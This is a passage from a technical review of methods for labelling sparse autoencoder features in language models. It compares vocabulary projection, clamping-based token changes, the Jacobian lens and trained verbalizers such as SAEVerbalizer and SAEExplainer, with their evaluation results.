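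The pattern across layers is much more stable. For the decoder reading, its rank correlation with the original layer-by-layer pattern stayed above 0.95 in all three models across that range of cut-offs. In Gemma 2, the share of passing features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to over 50% at the last layer.

The cut-offs also mean different things in different models. An entropy of 0.55 is lower than an even split between two tokens would give, while 2.91 corresponds to an even spread over about 18. A list can therefore pass in Llama with much flatter scores than in Gemma. For the encoder reading, which doesn't apply the final normalisation, the entropy cut-offs lie between 4.597 and 4.605, practically at the maximum. The typical feature's top 100 scores are almost equal in this reading, so the entropy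 test separates nearly flat lists from very slightly less flat ones.

In a sample of features from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B that passed the screen, one feature's top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another's are forms of "your" in several languages. A third has "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc". It passes easily because the strings are so similar, but the label "tokens beginning with ex" would explain little about what the feature is for. The spelling test also counts against groups of related words that share few letters, such as the names of the planets.

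To check the screen, Liu and Deng gave Llama 3 70B Instruct the top five tokens for each of many features and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. From each sampled layer, they used 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. Cohen's kappa between the model's answers and the screen's results averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but the sample excludes features that passed only one or two tests. Those are the difficult cases, so agreement over a whole dictionary would almost certainly be lower. The model was also given only the tokens, so its answers could confirm that the tokens were coherent but not that the feature affects them when it fires.

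Liu and Deng tested the effect separately by removing features while the model ran. They sampled 100 passing features in each of eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B. For each, they took the text on which Neuronpedia had recorded its highest activation, cut it off at the token where the feature peaked, and set the feature's activation to zero. They measured how far the logit of the feature's top VocabProj token moved. For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed all three tests, had a decoder direction of similar length, and was active at the same place.

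The median change for passing features ranged from 0.8 in layer 20 of Gemma to 7.1 in layer 40. A change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of just over 2, and a change of 7.1 alters them by a factor of more than 1,000. The medians for the comparison features were between 0.02 and 0.13. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

The medians are good evidence that a coherent token list usually identifies a token the feature influences, even with many layers in between. The gap between the two groups is less informative, because the comparison favoured the passing features. Each pair was judged on the passing feature's top token, at the point where that feature fired most strongly. The other feature had no specific connection with that token and may have been firing weakly, since Liu and Deng describe matching the lengths of the decoder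 directions but not the activations. They also report only the size of the change, so their figures don't show how often removing a feature lowered the token's logit, as VocabProj predicts, rather than raising it.

The experiment is further limited for rare features because it needed a recorded passage on which each feature fires, which excluded any feature that was dead in Neuronpedia's scan. The screen can be run just as easily on a dead feature, but the experiment gives no direct evidence that a dead feature with a coherent list would have the predicted effect.

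### Early layers and the Jacobian lens

VocabProj skips the later layers, so it is least reliable for features near the start of the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran an output test, in which a judge uses the label to pick out text generated with the feature clamped. They found that VocabProj labels did worse in early layers and gradually improved with depth.

The toy example shows how the reading can go wrong. Suppose the feature is in an early layer, and the later layers together swap the two entries of whatever it writes. The direction (0.7, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.7) by the end, which normalises to (0.2, 1.4). "Oven" then scores highest, at 2.6, ahead of "ice" at 1.8. VocabProj would still produce a label about cold, because it doesn't account for the swap.

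Many features in Gemma 2's early layers have coherent token lists, but these lists need careful interpretation. Gemma 2 uses a single matrix for input and output tokens, so a decoder direction that resembles the embedding of "ice" will also score highly for "ice" as an output. The feature may only be passing on the information that the current token is "ice". Liu and Deng's experiment suggests that such features affect the listed tokens, with a median change of 1.4 in layer 5. But an explainer model can't determine from the list alone whether a token activates the feature, is affected by it, or both.

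A newer technique takes the later layers into account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream at the same token and at all later ones. Averaging that effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text gives one matrix for each layer:

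$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens multiplies a vector by $J_\ell$ before the usual normalisation and unembedding. For a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the result would be $W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}_i)$. In the toy example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the two entries, and the lens would correctly rank "oven" first.

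Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens finds meaningful tokens in some earlier layers where the logit lens gives uninterpretable results. In roughly the first third of the model, however, the Jacobian lens's results are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable, so it probably helps most in the middle layers. The encoder reading works best in the first third of Llama, so it is the more promising method for the earliest layers, at least in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

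The matrix would add little computation to labelling a dictionary, because it is calculated once per layer for all the features there, and the 1,000 prompts don't have to activate any of them. But Gurnee and colleagues designed the lens for whole activations, which combine many features, and good results on those don't guarantee better labels for single decoder directions. Rare features may be a particular problem, because $J_\ell$ describes what the later layers do on average over ordinary text. Those layers may treat a direction differently in the unusual contexts where a rare feature fires, and the 1,000 prompts may well include none of those contexts.

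### Features that steer attention

Some features have an important effect on attention that doesn't show up as a group of tokens. Each head in an attention layer turns the residual stream at every token into a query and a key. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and draws information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. A feature can change the query, the key or both, and so change which parts of the text the model uses.

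Liu and Deng calculate this from the weights too. For a head in the next layer with query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$, they multiply the normalised decoder direction of feature $i$ by $W_Q$ to get $\mathbf{q}_i$, and that of feature $j$ by $W_K$ to get $\mathbf{k}_j$. The match between them is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. They convert each feature's scores against the whole dictionary into shares of attention that add up to 1. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to just ten other features or fewer. It counts as a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

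By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and just under 1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Deng acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a feature can qualify in any of many heads. The calculation also makes every feature in the dictionary compete for attention at once, although only a small fraction are active in any real text.

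Removing the flagged features changed attention in the predicted heads. In every layer tested, the typical effect was at least 43 times that of a comparison feature for query specialists, and at least 9 times for key hubs. These tests again used passages on which the features fire. Removing a key hub had a small absolute effect. Later tokens usually shifted about 0.1% of their attention or less in some layers, and up to about 0.3% in others.

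In both Gemma models, features that fail the token screen tend to interact more strongly with attention than features that pass, although the two groups overlap a lot. An incoherent token list is therefore weak evidence that a feature is noise. The feature may mainly direct attention, in which case the explainer model would be fabricating any VocabProj label for it. Liu and Deng identify these features but do not describe them. In principle, one could describe a query specialist by the features it attends to, if those features already had good labels.

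### What a token list can't express

Even when a feature acts directly on the output, its effect may be hard to express as a list of 50 tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of positional features, which depend on a token's position in the text. No token means "near the start of the document", so the tokens VocabProj returns for such a feature will not describe it.

Other features affect so many tokens that the top 50 may not be representative. Some features in GPT-2 small, for example, slightly promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. For one feature, the top ten tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full set of scores showed that it promoted tokens in capitals generally.

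A statistical test borrowed from genetics can detect such patterns. It checks whether a prepared set of tokens, such as all those in capitals, is concentrated towards the top of the feature's ranking. The test uses the whole vocabulary and needs no explainer model, but someone has to think of the right set in advance. Overlapping sets can also mislead. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, largely because the two sets share many words.

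Concepts that take several tokens to write are a more serious problem for rare features. The basic Jacobian lens has the same weakness, since it also assigns one direction to each token. Tokenisers generally give common words their own token and split uncommon ones into pieces, so the names of obscure drugs, villages or people are especially likely to be split. A feature for one of these drugs might promote only the next fragment of its name. A token list headed by that fragment could look like noise to the explainer model and fail Liu and Deng's screen, even if the feature works perfectly.

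## Labelling a feature by clamping it and measuring token changes

TokenChange measures a feature's effect on the output by running the language model on the same text twice, first normally and then with the feature clamped. VocabProj, the other output-only method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, can only estimate this effect because it never runs the model.

1. Draw 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from a text collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the Pile.
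2. Run the model and record the logit of every vocabulary token at each of the 1,024 positions.
3. Clamp the feature at a chosen value $m$, run the same prompts again and record the new logits.
4. For each vocabulary token $t$, average the change over all positions:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{j=1}^{1024}\left(\text{logit}^{\text{clamped}}_{j,t}-\text{logit}^{\text{normal}}_{j,t}\right)$$

5. Give the explainer model the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most, and ask for a description.

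The prompts don't have to relate to the feature, so any ordinary text will work, even for a feature that has never fired. Clamping feature $i$ at $m$ changes the model's vector from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z} + (m - h_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$. On most text the feature is inactive and $h_i$ is zero, so the clamp adds $m\,\mathbf{d}_i$, which doesn't depend on the encoder direction.

One can also summarise text that the model writes under clamping, instead of listing tokens. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this by giving a judge model 72 passages generated with a feature amplified or suppressed and 36 generated normally.

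### What the later layers contribute

In the toy example from the previous section, the later layers swap the two entries of the decoder direction (0.7, 0.1). Clamping the feature at 5 adds (3.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.5, 3.5) by the end of the model. If the final normalisation divides by 10, the logit of "oven" rises by 0.65 and that of "ice" by 0.45. Without requiring any knowledge of the swap, TokenChange correctly ranks "oven" first, unlike VocabProj.

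The Jacobian lens would also get this example right, but it uses an average matrix that describes small changes. TokenChange runs the actual layers with the feature at a particular strength, so it also detects effects that appear only when the feature is strong enough to activate something in a later layer.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". Its top five VocabProj tokens are all forms of "primary", but when Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its VocabProj list, but amplifying it produced text that repeatedly mentioned "lenses". Arad and colleagues didn't run TokenChange on these features, but it would probably put "school" and "lenses" near the top. The resulting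 labels would describe what the model predicts will come next, which is closer to the feature's effect on the output.

Such differences may not be typical. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual comparison of 100 features because they had the impression that its descriptions were often similar to VocabProj's, though they did not measure this. Some similarity is likely because part of what a feature writes to the residual stream reaches the output directly, and both methods capture that part.

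Their published examples show that the labels can still differ. For the layer 19 feature that fires on events and promotes time words, both labels mention weeks and weekends, but the TokenChange label adds programming or markup elements for templates. For another feature in that layer, the VocabProj label covers self-reflection, purpose and identity in literature or philosophy, and also mentions generalisation, while the TokenChange label is mainly about the word "general". The explainer model probably received forms of "general" in both lists but inferred more from the VocabProj list.

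Averaging over unrelated prompts can also hide an effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature may support an operation, such as copying, on values from the context. Suppose clamping a feature adds 5 to the logit of whichever name appeared earlier in the prompt. If each of the 32 prompts contains a different name, each name's logit rises by about 0.16 on average, and the top 20 tokens may include none of the names.

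The data from the two runs is enough to detect this. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts. It computes the cosine similarity between the logit changes in each context and the average changes, then averages the similarities. A value near 1 means that the feature has much the same effect in every context. If the value is low, the average token list describes few of the individual prompts well, and it makes more sense to look at the prompts separately.

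### Choosing the clamp value

Researchers often set the clamping strength from the feature's recorded activations. Danilov and colleagues, for instance, used twice the feature's peak activation in their data. A dead feature has no recorded peak, and a fixed strength would not suit every model because the scale of the residual stream varies widely between them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the stream's average length as about 1,577 in layer 20 of Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 35 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore changes the Qwen stream by less than 1% of its length and the Llama stream by almost 30%.

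One solution is to scale the clamp to the residual stream, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. Arad and colleagues instead used a multiple of the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt. Both methods work for a dead feature, but they fix the size of the intervention, and an intervention of the same size can have a large effect in one direction and hardly any in another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the size of the effect instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p_t$ is the normal probability that token $t$ comes next and $q_t$ is its probability under clamping, then

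$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence is zero if clamping changes nothing. Paulo and colleagues had already used its average over prompts to compare interventions at equal strength. They did this because a strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output for every prompt, an effect that is trivial to describe.

For their output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues set divergence targets of 0.25 and 0.5. They measured the divergence on a single next-token prediction, averaged over open-ended prompts such as "I think". Each target gave them one positive and one negative clamp value. They don't state which value they used for TokenChange, but the same procedure would work. One can start with a small value, double it until the divergence passes the target, then narrow the interval.

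To see what the targets mean, suppose a group of related tokens normally has a 1% chance of coming next, and clamping raises this chance while scaling down the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. A divergence of 0.25 then corresponds to a chance of about 26% for the group, 0.5 to about 42%, and 1 to about 65%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a target of 1, which made the text noticeably worse. One of their example features has a label about buying, viewing and downloading products. At 0.5, the model wrote a clumsy but readable sentence about buying a property. At 1, it wrote long runs of "purchase", mixed with "buy", "rent" and the Spanish "comprar". Pushing the feature equally hard in the negative direction produced strings of zeros and ones, or closing brackets. Repeating the output test on 800 Gemma 2 2B features with targets of 0.5 and 1 gave results similar to those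 with the original targets, presumably because a judge can easily match "purchase purchase purchase" to a label about buying. They kept the lower targets because higher ones produced text unlike anything the model would be likely to write.

TokenChange is less prone to this problem because it reads the logits on fixed text and never feeds the model's output back in, so a loop of repeated words can't build up. But the later layers still process an unusual vector.

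This way of setting the clamped value also works on a feature with no recorded activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the 0.25 and 0.5 targets to a feature in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B that never activated in Neuronpedia's scan and had a VocabProj label about gaming. The model wrote fluent sentences about game tutorials, poor game balance and looking for people to play with, although one passage was about a night of bowling.

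Reaching the target is not evidence that a feature is meaningful, because almost any direction will change the predictions if the push is strong enough. This includes the random decoder directions of features that failed in training.

### Whether a forced value shows the normal role

For small values of $m$, the logit changes are roughly proportional to $m$, so the ranking of tokens doesn't depend on the exact value. For very large values, the feature dominates the residual stream. If the feature is in the last layer, the model normalises $\mathbf{x} + m\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the rest of the residual stream, before it applies the unembedding matrix. As $m$ grows, the normalised sum approaches the normalised decoder direction, and the logits approach the VocabProj scores whatever the prompt. Something similar happens in earlier layers, because models such as Gemma and Llama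 also normalise the stream before each attention layer and MLP, so under an extreme clamp those layers receive almost no information about the text.

The effect can even reverse between the two extremes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose activation-based label is "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The model normally included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its own nature. Amplifying the feature lowered this rate to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, when it should have raised the rate or left it unchanged. At 500, the model often switched to a contemplative voice and wrote about pondering the nature of thought. Someone labelling the feature from this text would have called it introspection.

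Much of that text was poor, however. Only 12 of 96 answers at a strength of 500 were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 normally. A standard detector, which looks for very short answers and repeated words or characters, flagged none of them. A Gemma feature gave a cleaner result. Subtracting its direction at a strength of 200 cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and all the answers used a collective "we", while the text stayed about as varied as normal. But subtracting that much may well have pushed the feature's activation below zero, which can't happen in the SAE itself.

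Another Qwen feature behaved differently, raising philosophical vocabulary fairly steadily as its strength increased, with a slight drop at the highest strength. For a third feature, the expected vocabulary disappeared at a strength of 1,000 because nearly 90% of the output had become word loops or nonsense. A screen of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switches, but text quality had already collapsed at the strengths where a switch might have appeared, so nobody knows how common such switches are.

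Some side effects have little to do with the particular feature. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the Qwen stream in random directions at a strength of 1,000, vocabulary diversity fell to about 65% of normal. Running TokenChange on several random directions would show which tokens rise under any strong push, and one could discount those. It is also worth running TokenChange on the feature itself at two or three strengths. If the top tokens stay the same from a divergence of 0.1 to 0.5, the label at least doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of strength.

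Even if the token changes are stable across clamping strengths, they may not show what the feature does when it fires naturally. TokenChange holds the feature on throughout unrelated text, whereas a rare feature might normally fire on one token in a specific passage. Danilov and colleagues found features that make Gemma 3 4B abandon an assigned character and comment on the task as an AI assistant. Once the character had spoken, steering had this effect only if it covered at least part of a later user turn. Clamping such features on random passages from the Pile would be a poor way to find the effect.

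### Which features have clean effects

Arad and colleagues devised an output score that tests whether clamping promotes the tokens VocabProj lists. They take a feature's top 20 VocabProj tokens, amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked of those tokens in the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

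$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without amplification. A feature in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list scored 0.81, and amplifying it moderately gave a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair. The "primary" feature scored 0.000005.

In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, scores were typically near zero in the first half of the model and much higher in the last third. A cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The remaining features produced more of their VocabProj tokens when amplified, but this result is partly circular because the score and the measure of success both use those tokens.

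A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steered text expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Filtering features with a cut-off of 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These scores are about 1.9 and 1.2 times those of Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to lower scores published earlier by the AxBench team.

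A high output score confirms that a VocabProj list describes a real effect, but a low score is ambiguous because the score ignores tokens outside the list. A feature might consistently promote "school" and still score nearly zero if its list contained only forms of "primary". TokenChange helps most with features like this, many of which are in early layers.

A clean effect also doesn't imply that a feature is easy to interpret. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the next-token distribution. Among the features that steered best, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering was about zero or negative.

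Duan tried to predict, before any clamping, which features would have clean effects, using 300 features from each of four models. The study measured how consistent a feature's effect was across contexts and how much steering it disturbed other features in a later layer. Predictions based on several properties, including how crowded the region around a feature's decoder direction is and how broadly that direction affects the logits, were better than those based on firing frequency alone. The predictions were weakest for Gemma 2 2B, and the most useful property differed between models. When Duan used them to choose new features, those features were cleaner on both measures in GPT-2 small, but on only one in each of the other models.

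Some of these properties come from the weights, so one can calculate them even for a dead feature. Others, such as how often a feature fires with its neighbours, require scanning a corpus. Duan excluded features that almost never fired, so the predictions might not hold for them.

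## Models trained to describe a decoder direction in words

VocabProj and TokenChange produce lists of tokens, and a separate explainer model has to work out what the tokens have in common. Another approach is to insert the decoder direction into a language model's activations, as if it were the meaning of a word in the prompt, and ask the model to describe it. The answer can be any phrase, so the method could in principle identify an obscure drug or village whose name takes several tokens.

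### Self-explanation without training

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2B describe decoder directions without training it for the task. They adapted two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, in which a model describes activations copied into its prompt. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X" and begins the answer with "The meaning of the word 'X' is". At layer 2, they replace the residual stream at each "X" with the decoder direction multiplied by a chosen scale. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model completes the sentence.

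The result depends heavily on the scale. If it is too low, the model gives a range of contradictory answers, and if it is too high, the answers become so generic that they would fit almost any word. The best scale also differs between features. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that would help to choose it:

- **Self-similarity** is the cosine similarity between the decoder direction and the residual stream at the last prompt token, measured at layer 16. A high value suggests that the model has picked up the injected direction, but the value keeps rising after the answers have become generic.
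- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the first word of its answer. It often has a local minimum near the best scale and rises once the answers lose the feature's meaning.

A weighted difference between the two measurements worked better than either alone. Both can be computed without activating text, so they can be used on a dead feature. When self-similarity stays low at every scale, the description has often failed, though some descriptions with low self-similarity are correct and some with high self-similarity are wrong.

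*Self-explaining SAE features* compares the descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels for half the features in a layer 6 SAE, excluding cases where self-similarity stayed low. A judge model found agreement about 51% of the time with 32 descriptions per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and about 54% of the time with only the three best descriptions by the combined measure.

The team then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. Under a stricter one, the counts were 20 and 21. Under either standard, both were right in about 30 cases, which the judge had wrongly marked as disagreements. At the time, GPT-3.5 generated Neuronpedia's labels from a few passages per feature, so they weren't hard to match.

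The stricter standard made such a difference because the model tends to explain what a word means instead of identifying the word. One feature fires on words that begin with "Char", but the model described the feature as a gift, apparently by association with "charity". Asking the model to repeat "X" four times works somewhat better for features like this.

### How SAEVerbalizer works

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to describe in words a decoder direction injected into their own activations. They call such a model a verbalizer. They trained a separate verbalizer for each SAE, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and SAEs with 262,000 features.

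The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At the layer where the SAE was trained, the method adds the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual stream at each of the last four prompt tokens:

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four vectors before the injection, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2. Suppose the average length is 10 and the decoder direction is (0.7, 0.1), as in the earlier toy example. That direction has a length of about 0.71, so the formula scales it to length 2 and adds (1.98, 0.28). The added vector has the same length relative to $\bar{n}$ for every feature, however long the feature's decoder direction is.

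Meng and colleagues freeze all layers up to the injection point so that the SAE's directions keep their meaning. They train the layers above it, along with the final normalisation and the output matrix, to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. They compute the loss only on the label's tokens. Once trained, the verbalizer writes a label of at most 15 tokens for any direction.

The labels needed a lot of cleaning first. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

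They therefore had another language model look at up to 12 of each feature's strongest passages. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern was and how specific the label was, and counted the passages that the label fitted. A training pair needed at least 4 on both ratings and a label that fitted at least 87.5% of the passages. Features in the strictest test sets, called gold, needed 5 on both ratings.

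The main measure is reference agreement, the share of test features for which a judge model rates the new label as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. For layer 16 of the 27B model, fine-tuning on 48,000 pairs raised agreement from 1.2% to 56.1% on 1,000 gold features sampled from the whole dictionary. Training on only 1,500 pairs produced most of this gain, bringing agreement to 41.3%.

The 1.2% probably makes training look more valuable than it is, because the untrained 27B model had one fixed injection strength and a prompt that had not been tuned for it. Kharlapenko and colleagues got agreement on about half their features with an untrained model, although they tried many scales and used less strictly chosen labels. Training clearly removes the need to search for a scale. When Meng and colleagues retrained the verbalizer at values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, agreement stayed between 53% and 56%.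 It fell to 16.2% only at 0.01.

Agreement also depends on the size of the model and the depth of the layer. These figures are for gold features from the whole dictionary after training on 12,000 pairs:

| Approximate depth | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 14.6% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Halfway | 17.1% | 30.4% | 39.6% |
| Two-thirds | 8.6% | 20.6% | 37.1% |
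| 85% | 4.2% | 10.0% | 20.2% |

The bottom right figure is for layer 53, where doubling the training data raised agreement to 24.5%. VocabProj, by contrast, improves towards the end of the model, so a verbalizer may be most useful where VocabProj is weakest. Meng and colleagues point out that injecting a direction late leaves few layers to turn it into words. Each row also uses different SAEs, so some of the decline may come from the features themselves.

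### Other dictionaries and other models

A trained verbalizer can label features from a different SAE for the same layer without further training. The layer 16 verbalizer reached 65.9% on gold features from an SAE with 65,000 features, higher than on the SAE it was trained on. But two SAEs trained on the same layer are likely to have many similar features. Meng and colleagues kept training and test features apart within each SAE, and they don't describe removing near-copies across the two. Some of the 65.9% may therefore come from features that closely resemble ones the verbalizer saw in training.

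For an SAE from another language model, the direction first has to be translated. Meng and colleagues run the same text through both models and train an affine adapter, $A(\mathbf{x}) = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, to predict the verbalizer's residual stream from the other model's at the same token. A decoder direction is a change to the residual stream, so it becomes

$$A(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d}_i) - A(\mathbf{x}) = W\mathbf{d}_i$$

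and the constant $\mathbf{b}$ drops out. Training the adapter takes ordinary text but no labels and no record of where features fire. In these experiments the models shared a tokeniser, which made it easy to line up their tokens.

The 27B verbalizer's descriptions agreed with the reference for 17.4% of the 1B model's gold features, compared with 14.7% for the 1B model's own verbalizer. For the 4B model, translation lowered agreement from 39.4% to 32.1%.

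*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) found that a model generally explains its own computations better than another model does, even a more capable one. The 4B result fits that pattern, but the 1B result doesn't, perhaps because a model that small writes poor descriptions of anything. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did considerably better than a method based on the nearest known SAE features, which is evidence that such models do more than look up the most similar feature they know.

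Meng and colleagues give some examples that support the same conclusion. Injecting a direction for exhaustion together with one for deadlines produced the label "deadlines and exhaustion", and a direction for rivers combined with one for overflowing produced "river overflow". They selected these examples, which therefore don't show how often such combinations work.

### What agreement with a reference label measures

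Reference agreement measures whether a label matches Neuronpedia's, so a better label can count as a mistake. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's is "forever". The feature consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", so the verbalizer's label is more precise, but a strict judge could reject it.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, show that a model can surpass the labels it learned from. They leave the language model entirely frozen and train only a small function that adjusts the direction before injection:

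$$f(\mathbf{v}) = \alpha\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, this function has 4,097 trainable parameters, one for the scale $\alpha$ and 4,096 for the vector $\mathbf{b}$. Pepper and colleagues then had a model write short conversations to fit each label and checked whether the corresponding feature fired on them.

In Llama 3.3 70B, conversations based on labels from a slightly larger version of the adapter made the feature fire 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the original labels. Part of the gap comes from selection, since the adapter wrote six labels per feature and the researchers kept the one that scored best in a first round. When they added five paraphrases of each original label and selected in the same way, the rate for the original labels rose to 60.4%. In Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter scored 38.9%, about the same as the paraphrases at 39.1%.

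One 8B feature had the original label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Only 2% of conversations written from that label activated the feature. The adapter's labels described event listeners and callback functions in code, and 98% to 100% of conversations written from them activated it. These better labels might well have failed a test of agreement with the original label. Pepper and colleagues compare the improvement to regression, where a line fitted through many noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points themselves.

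Agreement can be misleading in the other direction too, because a verbalizer learns to imitate activation-based labels, including what they miss. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on business competition and moves the model's text towards war. An activation-based reference would agree with the label "business competition" but not with "war". Training therefore encourages the verbalizer to guess what makes a feature fire, even though it receives only the direction that the feature writes. This means its label is not good evidence about the feature's effect on the output.

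### SAEExplainer and training on activations

Rewarding a model for labels that make the feature fire can reduce the dependence on reference labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages.

They start by fine-tuning a model on Neuronpedia labels, much as Meng and colleagues did. They inject the direction at a single placeholder token after the second layer, whichever layer the feature comes from, and scale it to the full length of the residual stream there. This is the same formula with $\alpha$ = 1.

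Next, the model writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label, and the rejected label is the best of those that score at least 15% lower. For example, if the six scores are 20, 18, 16, 9, 0 and 0, the label that scored 20 is preferred and the one that scored 16 is rejected. Choosing a close competitor makes the comparison harder than choosing a label that failed completely.

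The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred label and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a label, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred label becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. He and colleagues run two rounds of this training, and the improved model generates new candidate labels for the second.

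They tested 300 unseen features in each of six layers. The generation score is the share of texts written from a label that push the feature above half its highest activation on Neuronpedia. The other two columns are the input test and the output test, and guessing on the output test would give 33%. These are the results for two of the layers:

| Model and layer | Source of labels | Generation | Input test | Output test |
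|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Neuronpedia, default | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| | Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| | SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | Neuronpedia, default | 16.2% | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| | Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 18.6% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| | SAEExplainer | 26.6% | 51.0% | 38.3% |

SAEExplainer's labels did much better than the default Neuronpedia labels it started from, and usually somewhat better than GPT-5's. The improvement was mostly on the input test. In the Llama layer, the first round of preference training raised scores by 20 points on the input test and 5 on the output test. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, all the labels scored close to chance on the output test.

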